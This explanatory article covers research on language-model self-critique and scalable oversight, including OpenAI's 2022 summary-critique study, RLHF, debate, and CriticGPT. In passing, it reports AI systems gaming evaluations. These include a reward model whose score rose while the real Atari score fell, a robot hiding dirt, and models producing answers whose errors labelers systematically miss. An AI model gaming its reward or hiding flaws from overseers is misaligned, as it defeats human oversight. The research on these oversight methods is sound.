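# Language-model self-critique and the gaps between generating, discriminating and critiquing

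## Why people want models to criticize answers

In research on language models, self-critique means having a model point out flaws in an answer written by the same model or a copy with the same training. A critique names a specific flaw in ordinary language, for instance that a summary of a story omits the setting. Interest in self-critique comes largely from AI safety, where researchers hope that critiques will help people judge work they cannot easily judge alone. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) framed most of the subject in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Working at OpenAI, they trained models to criticize summaries and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws. They then compared three abilities of the same model: writing an answer, recognizing that an answer is flawed, and naming the flaw. On summaries, the models were better at recognizing flawed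 answers than at naming the flaws.

### How people's judgments enter training

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text. They run a neural network over a very large body of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that at each point it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model can continue almost any document this way, but a likely continuation of a question may not be a good answer to it.

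Supervised fine-tuning is the usual next step. Labelers, the people a developer pays to write, rate or criticize answers, write good answers to sample tasks, and the developer continues the next-token training on these demonstrations. Researchers also call this behavioral cloning, since the model learns to do what a labeler would have done. Saunders and colleagues trained their models this way on both summaries and critiques. They computed the training loss only on the tokens of the human demonstration, so on a critique task the model learned to imitate the critique and not the passage or the answer under review. The method is limited because labelers can demonstrate only what they can do themselves.

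In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers rate or compare answers that the model has produced, which is easier than writing good answers themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could work out the commands for its joints, but most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one. A second network, the reward model, learns from the labelers' judgments to predict how they would score a new answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what the system should achieve, which people supply, from how to achieve it, which the algorithm finds.

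Training of this kind rewards whatever labelers approve of, and labelers make mistakes. Occasional carelessness does limited harm because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, the noise averages out with enough ratings. A systematic blind spot is worse because more ratings from the same people will not correct it. If labelers always overlook a certain kind of security hole, code with the hole earns as much reward as code without it, and more if the hole makes the program shorter or faster. OpenAI's summary of that work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), warns that models may learn to give answers that look good but contain errors people systematically miss.

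Something similar happened in an experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, in which researchers froze a learned reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it. The score assigned by the reward model kept rising while the real game score plummeted. The researchers could check the real score, but for a long essay or a large program there may be nothing to check against except more human judgment. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls RLHF "fundamentally limited" by people's capacity to evaluate model output.

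### Scalable oversight

The general name for this difficulty is scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats it mainly as a shortage of human attention. In its example, the developers of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how satisfied the user would be after hours of inspection. For most training examples they can make only a crude check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot could pass that check by hiding the dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a harder case, supervising systems that may surpass people at most of the skills a task requires. More hours of inspection would help with the robot but may not help with the tasks that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano,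 Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, where one person can neither do the job nor take in enough of it to judge how well it went.

Developers increasingly use models instead of people to rate answers. This eases the shortage of human attention, but according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), these models are typically weaker than the systems they oversee, so the difficulty of evaluating a more capable system's work remains.

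Critique assistance grew out of three 2018 proposals for using models to help people supervise models. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with copies of the improved model. In debate, two models take turns arguing before a human judge. This method relies on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which uses RLHF to train models to help with parts of the evaluation. For example, a person judging a fantasy novel would get a plot summary, a report on the characters and a grammar check from models whose work is simple enough to judge directly.

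All three are still mainly research programs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether they work for research tasks that lack a well-defined standard of success.

Critique assistance is a simple method related to these schemes. A model performs the base task, meaning the task people want to judge, such as summarizing what a text says on a topic. The same model then writes critiques of its answer, and a person reads them before judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both jobs so that the critic would not be weaker than the writer. They expected that if the model could detect a mistake when answering, it could also detect it when criticizing.

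The scheme makes sense only if checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. To find a bug in a two-thousand-line billing program, a reviewer has to understand how the parts work together and think of inputs the programmer missed. Even if she finds nothing after a day, she cannot be sure the program has no bugs. But if she reads in a critique that the function for monthly totals skips the last day of any month with 31 days, she can run that one function on a January invoice and know within minutes whether the complaint is right. She does not have to trust the critic, because checking a false complaint takes only those few minutes.

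Answers to some questions are hard to judge. Saunders and colleagues mention the question of how to solve climate change, where judging an answer may require settling complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues made the argument more exact using computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Saunders and colleagues then applied it to critiques. The analogy treats a person as a computer limited to polynomial time, so the number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n (n² is allowed, but 2ⁿ is not). The model has unlimited computing power. The aim is to work out which questions the two can settle together, given what the person has to do. Let q be the question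 and H the person's judgment, a procedure that ends in yes or no.

With demonstrations, a person answers the question and the model copies her. Her judgment depends only on the question, written H(q), and this method can reach only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Training on demonstrations doesn't push the model beyond these problems, however powerful it is.

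With human evaluation, the arrangement in RLHF, the model proposes an answer x and the person only checks it. The problems within reach now have the form

∃x H(q, x),

or "there is an x that she accepts". This is the class NP, whose problems have solutions that are quick to verify, whether or not they are quick to find. (Saunders and colleagues write "NP/co-NP"; co-NP is the mirror class, in which the quick check establishes a "no".) Leike and colleagues illustrate NP with the search for a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. On a map of towns and roads, known methods for finding such a tour can take exponential time in the worst case, but anyone can verify a proposed tour by following it and ticking off the towns. Most computer scientists believe, without having proved it, that NP is larger than P. Leike and colleagues take this as support for the view that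 evaluating is often easier than producing.

Some answers are hard even to check. Suppose a planner wants to close at most a tenth of the roads on the map so that no such tour remains. The list of closures is short, but there is no known quick way to verify that it does the job, because a tour may survive that nobody has noticed. Yet if someone produces a surviving tour, the planner can verify it at once, and it refutes the list. The tour serves as a critique. Problems like this have the form

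∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "there is an answer x that she still accepts whatever critique y anyone brings". As Saunders and colleagues put it, the task is to find an answer to which no recognizable critique exists. Such problems make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes with P at the bottom and NP on the first level. The person on this level never has to assess the answer unaided. She has to recognize a valid critique when she sees one.

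Two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modeling both belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Critiques of critiques lead to the third. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Irving and colleagues stress that these are "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. A more immediate difficulty is that H makes no mistakes in the proof, whereas a human labeler may accept an argument because she already agreed with its conclusion (psychologists call this belief bias), fail to follow a technical step, or lose track of a long exchange. Her mistakes won't simply average out, because of the quantifiers. Since ∀y covers every possible critique, one false but persuasive complaint is enough to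 defeat a sound answer, and a critic that searches for complaints that succeed will tend to find it. Similarly, ∃x is satisfied by any answer whose flaw she cannot recognize even after someone has pointed it out. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' own capacity limits debate in practice, and that experiments are needed to determine whether people are above that threshold.

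The critic in the analogy is also idealized, because it finds a valid critique whenever one exists. A real critic is a trained model that makes a few attempts, and it can miss the flaw or fail to express it. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers no way to reveal a problem the model cannot put into words.

### Producing, telling and saying

People can also recognize a flaw without being able to explain it. Someone may see at once that a smile in a photograph is false but be unable to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues observe that a person may well know how to smile convincingly for a camera and still have trouble explaining why another smile looks inauthentic. By contrast, pointing out what is wrong with a poor plot tends to be easier than writing a good story.

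Generation is a language model's ability to produce an answer, discrimination is its ability to tell whether an answer is flawed, and critique is its ability to state the flaw so that a person can check it. If a model can tell that an answer is bad but produces no usable critique, a person who relies on its critiques may approve the answer and training may reward it, even though the model could have supplied a warning.

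Researchers can measure the gaps between a model's abilities to generate, discriminate and critique, but it is harder to interpret them. A model that is better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining the difference may be detecting particular flaws and failing to report them. Or it may be responding to some statistical sign of poor work, such as a careless labeler's writing style, and may have no particular flaw to report.

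## Whether model-written critiques help people find flaws

Model-written critiques are useful for oversight only if they help people catch flaws they would otherwise have missed. Saunders and colleagues tested this with labelers who reviewed short summaries. Labelers who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws than those who did not, and they caught more of the errors that other labelers had planted. Later studies of whether AI assistance also helps people reach correct verdicts on questions they find hard have had mixed results.

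### One model for six tasks

The study's base task was topic-based summarization, in which the model reads a passage and answers a question about one aspect of it in up to a paragraph. In one published example, the passage is about a quiet king who gives no orders and does whatever needs doing himself. The story's closing words reveal that he is Steve, the default player character in the video game Minecraft. The question asks for the story's setting. The answer describes the king and the narrator and says the story is set in a medieval kingdom, but it doesn't mention Minecraft.

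The second task is to write a critique. In this case, the critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Labelers who wrote critiques for the training data had to limit each one to a single issue and make it specific, so a remark like "This answer could be better" was too broad.

The researchers trained the same model on four more tasks. In the critiqueability task, the model judges whether an answer contains any flaw. In the helpfulness task, it judges whether a particular critique is valid and helpful. For the Minecraft answer and its critique, both judgments should be "yes". Instead of having the model write out "yes" or "no", the researchers took the probabilities it assigned to the two words and calculated

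Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]).

For an answer this number is the critiqueability score, and for a critique it is the helpfulness score.

The other two tasks are forms of revision. In conditional refinement, the model receives a critique and rewrites the answer to address it. In the example, the revised story takes place in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft. In direct refinement, the model has to improve the answer without seeing a critique.

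The model always produces a critique on the critique task, even if the answer is perfect, so some of its critiques will be baseless. The critiqueability score can help decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score whether to keep it.

For the training data, labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles, mostly news. They wrote one to eight questions for each passage. Usually one of these was on a topic the passage did not cover, so the correct answer was empty. The topics had to require more than a keyword search. Most passages had fewer than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words.

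Most of the tasks involve judging a model's output, so the researchers had to collect the data in rounds. Labelers first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. Labelers then criticized, rated and improved that model's answers, which gave the researchers enough data to train a model to write critiques. In the third round, labelers read 8 to 16 of the model's critiques for each answer and marked the helpful ones. The final training set for topic-based summarization contained 15,277 critique examples, 31,279 critiqueability examples and 41,724 helpfulness examples.

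The critiqueability labels were a by-product of the second round. If a labeler wrote no critique of an answer, the researchers counted the answer as flawless. A model trained on these labels learns to predict whether a labeler would find something to criticize, which is slightly different from whether the answer has a flaw.

One model was trained on all of this data so that the critic would have whatever knowledge the writer had. But joint training does not guarantee that the model will use everything it has learned about summaries when it writes a critique.

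### The assistance experiment

For the test with people, the researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than those used in training, hoping that the extra length would make the effect of assistance easier to see. Each labeler received a question and an answer and wrote as many different critiques of the answer as possible, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Labelers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

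Some labelers worked without model critiques. Others saw eight critiques sampled from the researchers' best model at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). The software removed duplicates, sorted the critiques by helpfulness score and displayed the scores. Labelers could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

The model wrote some of the answers, and a labeler wrote others honestly. The same labeler also wrote misleading answers, each with a deliberate flaw meant to be serious but hard to detect. These three kinds of answer, each reviewed with and without assistance, made six conditions. For each question, six labelers who had not seen the passage before took one condition each. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7, with 7 for a perfect answer, and graded every flaw as minor, medium, major or critical.

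Labelers with assistance found more flaws in all three kinds of answer. The main results were as follows, with ± marking one standard error.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model answers | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
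| Share of critiques judged valid, misleading answers | 73% | 71% |

Most of the critiques that assisted labelers submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted labelers wrote, but their total was only about 50% higher than that of unassisted labelers, so they must have written fewer of their own. The model may have already named the flaws they would have found, or they may have searched less carefully once they had a list.

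Assistance had little effect on how long labelers worked. Assisted labelers spent slightly longer, but only because they recorded more flaws, and each additional flaw was associated with about one more minute of work.

One published sample shows how a critique can help. A passage described the duties of two Azerbaijani institutions, and the misleading answer claimed that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offenses "by the judges and ministry staff". The passage gave the ministry no authority over judges. The unassisted labeler missed this planted error and complained instead that the answer left out several duties. The assisted labeler adopted a model-written critique that identified the error.

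The benefit is harder to see in another sample, where the model summarized what a text says about asynchronous programming, a way of running several tasks at once. The unassisted labeler gave the summary 7 out of 7. The assisted labeler gave it 5 and listed three omissions, including that it did not call the scheduler an "event loop". Omitting that detail hardly makes the summary misleading, though a stricter reader might want it.

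Earlier in the project, the researchers had also compared different amounts of assistance. Labelers found an average of 0.74 flaws per answer without help, 1.06 with four model-written critiques and 1.31 with eight, so the second four critiques added almost as much as the first four. Labelers took an average of 5.8 minutes with four critiques and about 6.3 minutes with none or eight, a difference small enough to be chance. Highlighting supporting quotations saved them a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved nearly as much time.

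### Why the researchers planted flaws

Counting critiques does not measure whether they are correct. A labeler who reads eight plausible complaints may accept one that is false. A misleading critique of a good answer then looks the same in the data as a valid critique of a bad answer, because both add one to the number of flaws found and lower the answer's rating.

People often accept what a model suggests. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators labeled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make the annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against labels made with its own suggestions, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

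Experimenters can be sure that a planted flaw exists. The labelers who wrote the misleading answers also recorded the critique they had in mind. They later checked whether other labelers had found it and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

Saunders and colleagues describe the increase in planted flaws found as 50%, but by their own figures the share rose from 27% to 45%, an increase of about two thirds. The 50% figure is closer to the rise in valid critiques per answer, which was 55%. The sample was too small to estimate the increase precisely. If each percentage were off by one standard error, in opposite directions, the increase could be as low as 25% or as high as 127%. The evidence that assistance helped at all is stronger, because the gap of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error (treating the two groups as independent).

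The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so assisted labelers did not become noticeably more gullible. But because they wrote more critiques, they also wrote more invalid ones, roughly 0.39 per answer compared with 0.23 without assistance. A model trained on these judgments would therefore receive more criticism, both deserved and undeserved. Saunders and colleagues also report that assisted labelers found more critiques that were both valid and novel, 0.24 ± 0.06 per answer compared with 0.18 ± 0.05. That difference is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

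The validity check covered only the misleading answers. For the model's ordinary answers, labelers found flaws 78% of the time with assistance and 54% without it. Nobody had a list of the true flaws in those answers, so some of the increase could come from complaints that a careful judge would reject.

### From finding flaws to judging answers

In RLHF, labelers often choose the better of two answers, and the researchers had hoped to show that critiques improve these choices. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but the small improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because it required too much labeling.

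Comparisons are an inefficient way to measure a small effect. Each one can take several minutes and has only two possible outcomes, and labelers in the project agreed with each other only about 75% of the time. The researchers would have needed about 1,600 comparisons in each group to distinguish an accuracy of 78% from one of 75% by two standard errors. A labeler who lists flaws provides more information in about the same time.

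The standard of correctness also biased the results against assistance. If all five unassisted people overlooked a serious error and a critique revealed it to the sixth, the experiment would count the sixth person's better judgment as a mistake. This bias cannot fully explain the results, because human-written critiques did produce a measurable gain. The model's critiques were also less useful, and labelers in a separate evaluation judged them helpful substantially less often than critiques written by people.

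In the successful experiment, critiques helped labelers list flaws, including some that were certainly real. It remained uncertain whether critiques would also have helped them choose better between answers, so the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers first aimed for.

### Limits of the 2022 result

The critic learned from the same group of labelers it later assisted. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make the labelers more careful at their task. They also acknowledge that a model trained only on human demonstrations is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Such a critic can help a tired or hurried reader, but the test provides less evidence about blind spots that all the labelers share.

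Most of the additional flaws were minor, and complaints about coverage, meaning that the summary left something out, increased the most. Assisted labelers also found more major and critical flaws and made modestly more complaints about accuracy. Coverage complaints are easy to produce because every summary leaves things out. Since adopting a critique took only one click, assisted labelers may have recorded small omissions that unassisted labelers noticed but did not bother to write down. This is less of a concern for the planted flaws, because the people who planted them tried to make them severe.

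The task was also easy. OpenAI estimates that a person needs about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and labelers who doubted a critique could check it against the passage. Saunders and colleagues warn that positive results on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. A reviewer of a long proof or a large program may be unable to check a critique so quickly, and would then have to decide how far to trust the critic.

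When the study came out, Paul Christiano, who helped develop iterated amplification and debate and had previously worked with the OpenAI team, considered it probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting. He thought the test with planted flaws was the study's cleanest evaluation, although he was not fully satisfied with how it controlled for time. He found the assistance "a little bit helpful" and the result promising, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach works in practice. He expected that researchers would soon be able to show a much clearer benefit.

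### Later experiments with harder questions

The 2022 finding still holds for noticing flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites it and later work on code by McAleese and colleagues as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but cautions that critics can invent problems. There is no similarly clear evidence that critiques make people's verdicts more accurate on hard questions outside code review.

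Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested critiques on questions that people could not answer well alone. Their 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and the multiple-choice questions came from the hardest part of a Chinese high-school mathematics test and from a reading test for English majors. Without AI, participants answered 44% of the mathematics questions and 34% of the English questions correctly. In one stage, they saw two answers from a language model before choosing their own. In the next, they also saw two critiques in which the same model compared those answers. The experiment used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

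| Questions and model | Accuracy with AI answers | Accuracy with AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% |

With critiques, human accuracy rose in three settings and fell in one. All the human scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 judgments for each. If so, people gave two, one and five more correct answers with critiques in the first three settings, and two fewer in the last. With samples of that size, each percentage has a standard error of about six points, so the experiment can't establish a benefit in any single setting.

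Wen and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion because they compare the accuracy of people who had read the critiques with the accuracy of the critiques themselves. People were 5 to 9 points more accurate in three of the four settings and slightly less accurate in the fourth. This suggests that they did not simply accept the model's conclusions. But the comparison does not isolate what the critiques contributed, because the participants could also see the original answers.

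#### When the assistant is wrong

Assistance may help people when the assistant is right and harm them when it is wrong, and an average can hide these opposite effects. Oversight depends heavily on what happens when the assistant is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated the two effects in a study at Google DeepMind. Participants checked whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Their assistant was a fact-checking model that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

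Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1% of the time. The researchers therefore focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, where people did better than it did. They compared one unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of the fact-checker's output for these sentences.

The only assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy was showing people search results and selected quotations without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. People who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without assistance. When the fact-checker's undisclosed verdict was correct, this assistance raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% compared with 61.5%, not a significant difference.

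Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised people's accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the fact-checker was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who had no help, even though the instructions warned participants several times that the information could be misleading. The two effects largely canceled out.

A critique in the 2022 sense is a claim that something is wrong, but it can also show the reader where to check. The DeepMind results suggest that the second function is safer. If a critique quotes the sentence that contradicts a summary, the reader can examine that evidence instead of having to trust an argument. Jain and colleagues did not test critiques in this form, so the comparison is only suggestive.

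The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with more experienced participants, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than they were without help.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern on more varied questions, including ones on expert-level science, long documents and detecting deception. When GPT-5-mini had low confidence on a question, participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where participants improved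 by 17.4 percentage points. They improved by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that people mainly adopted correct suggestions and did not reliably catch the model's errors.

These participants saw candidate answers without critiques of them. A critic might expose errors better, since that is its purpose. But it could share the weakness that produced the error, particularly if it is a copy of the model that wrote the answer.

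#### Showing people the other side

People who research a model's answers themselves may still end up trusting wrong ones. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants judged answers from a model they were told was usually but not always right. In one of the paper's two studies, participants could research the answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong answers. The guidance produced no overall advantage.

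In the other study, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve overall accuracy, but it helped on questions the model answered incorrectly. A critique of the model's answer might help in the same way, by giving readers a reason to doubt it. But when the model is right, a persuasive argument for the other answer can mislead people.

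Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that part of this success probably came from people who already knew some answers that the model lacked. Such people can use their own answer when they have one and otherwise defer to the model, without detecting any flaw in its reasoning. This advantage shrinks as models learn more. An evaluation of critique assistance therefore needs to compare assisted people both with people working alone and with a policy of accepting whatever the model says.

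A critique can also influence people through its choice of what to mention. In a small feasibility study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, and nobody knows which ratings were more accurate. But people who read the same critique may notice the same strengths and weaknesses, which could explain the closer agreement. If so, asking more people would be less likely to reveal a mistake in the critique.

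Debate is one possible remedy, because a second model challenges the first. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultation with a single AI adviser. Debate made their judgments more accurate and their confidence better matched to their accuracy, even when they had begun with strong opinions. In the DeepMind study, a one-turn debate neither helped nor harmed people, who may have ignored it. The COVID-19 experiment compared debate with an adviser that argued for one answer, so it does not show whether a second debater is more useful than a plain critique.

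## Missed flaws, invented flaws and trivial complaints

A critic can miss a serious flaw, report a flaw that isn't there, or object to something that hardly matters. In work on code, researchers call an invented flaw a hallucinated bug and a trivial objection a nitpick.

An example published by McAleese and colleagues illustrates the difference between these failures. A user asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code converted the requested path to an absolute path and checked whether it began with "/safedir". This is a security hole, because a file in a directory called "/safedir-old" would also pass the check. A critic that didn't mention the hole would have missed a serious flaw, while one that warned about paths like "/safedir/../secrets" would have invented a flaw, because converting to an absolute path already resolves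 the "..". OpenAI's critic found the real hole, but it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which it suggested could create "unintended vulnerabilities". The user had not asked to write to the files.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of real flaws that a critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. Suppose a program has four serious bugs and a critic makes five comments. Three comments identify different serious bugs, one describes a bug that doesn't exist, and one correctly points out a badly chosen variable name. The critic's recall for serious bugs is 75%. Its precision is 80% if the comment about the name counts as right, but 60% if nitpicks count as failures. A more cautious critic that makes two comments, each identifying a different serious bug, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

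Precision also depends on how common flaws are. A critic might object to 80% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones. If 500 out of 1,000 programs are flawed, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 are flawed, the same critic raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 30% are correct. High precision on programs that all contain bugs therefore doesn't guarantee that few of its alarms will be false in ordinary use.

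### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticize code written by ChatGPT. It follows directly from the 2022 work on summaries, where the critic learned by imitating human critiques, but its training also included RLHF. It reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer.

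To use RLHF, the researchers needed labelers who could tell good critiques from bad ones. As in the 2022 study, they made this easier by planting known flaws. They paid labelers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, a step they call tampering, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also asked the labelers to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

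The same labeler then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the labeler's own bug descriptions. The labeler rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it identified the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others. Labelers agreed more often about whether a critique had caught the inserted bug than about its other qualities.

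The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used it to train the critic with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The overall ranking combined all the qualities into one judgment, so the reward depended on how labelers weighed a missed bug against an invented one. Labelers had instructions to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

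Tampering with the training code seems to have been essential, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect that labelers' disagreements about critiques of unaltered code made the reward model worse.

#### Searching for a better critique

The researchers also used the reward model after training, in a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to select a piece of code and comment on it. It samples four versions, keeps the two with the highest reward scores, and forces each of them to continue with another quotation. The first round produces four critiques and each of the next three produces eight, making 28 in all. From these the program selects the critique with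 the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique with five comments has a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the longer one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers could therefore get more or fewer comments by changing the modifier, without retraining the critic. At the standard setting, CriticGPT made four comments on average.

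### How well CriticGPT found bugs

The researchers compared CriticGPT with labelers from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These labelers reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. On naturally occurring bugs, meaning errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier labeler had caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also gives a figure of 63%, but for how often people preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT as a critic. Both figures are correct because the two comparisons came out at 62.8% and 62.7%.

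The difference was larger on inserted bugs, where raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Even ChatGPT, prompted to act as a critic, caught many more of these bugs than the labelers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because labelers wrote fewer comments. Some labelers also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers are certain that some people could outperform the models, so the comparison is with the labelers OpenAI employed, not the best available programmers.

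Larger models also catch more bugs without special training. McAleese and colleagues extrapolated from several model sizes to estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT did not use the search. They call the extrapolation naive. It also relies on inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had mostly trained on, so CriticGPT's advantage on other bugs could be smaller.

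In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic identified a problem, a labeler reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, the labeler said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second labelers who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

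The comparison probably makes the critic look better than it is. Labelers reviewed answers that the critic had singled out, whereas the 6% appears to describe "flawless" answers in general. Some labelers may also have marked an answer down because of a false complaint, since they had no list of known errors to check against. Even so, the result suggests that a critic can direct scarce human attention to answers that deserve a second look, though about three quarters of its complaints did not lead labelers to mark the answer down substantially.

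CriticGPT succeeded at finding bugs, but critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly improve labelers' performance on a harder task. Labelers saw two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but used little computation on each critique. They expected the test to become more informative as critics improved.

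### More complete critiques contain more false claims

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. The researchers could use the search to choose a point on this trade-off, but not to determine which point was best. That would have required training separate versions of ChatGPT on data collected with more and less cautious critics, which was too expensive.

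Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious. Without the search, its comments were more precise than ChatGPT's, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive. Adding the search made them more comprehensive. CriticGPT still reported far more invented bugs and nitpicks than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT.

People could remove some of the false claims. In one experiment, labelers started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete each comment or add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. Raters preferred these joint critiques to those of unassisted people about 60% of the time. The joint critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. The researchers could not match this balance by adjusting the length of the model's critiques.

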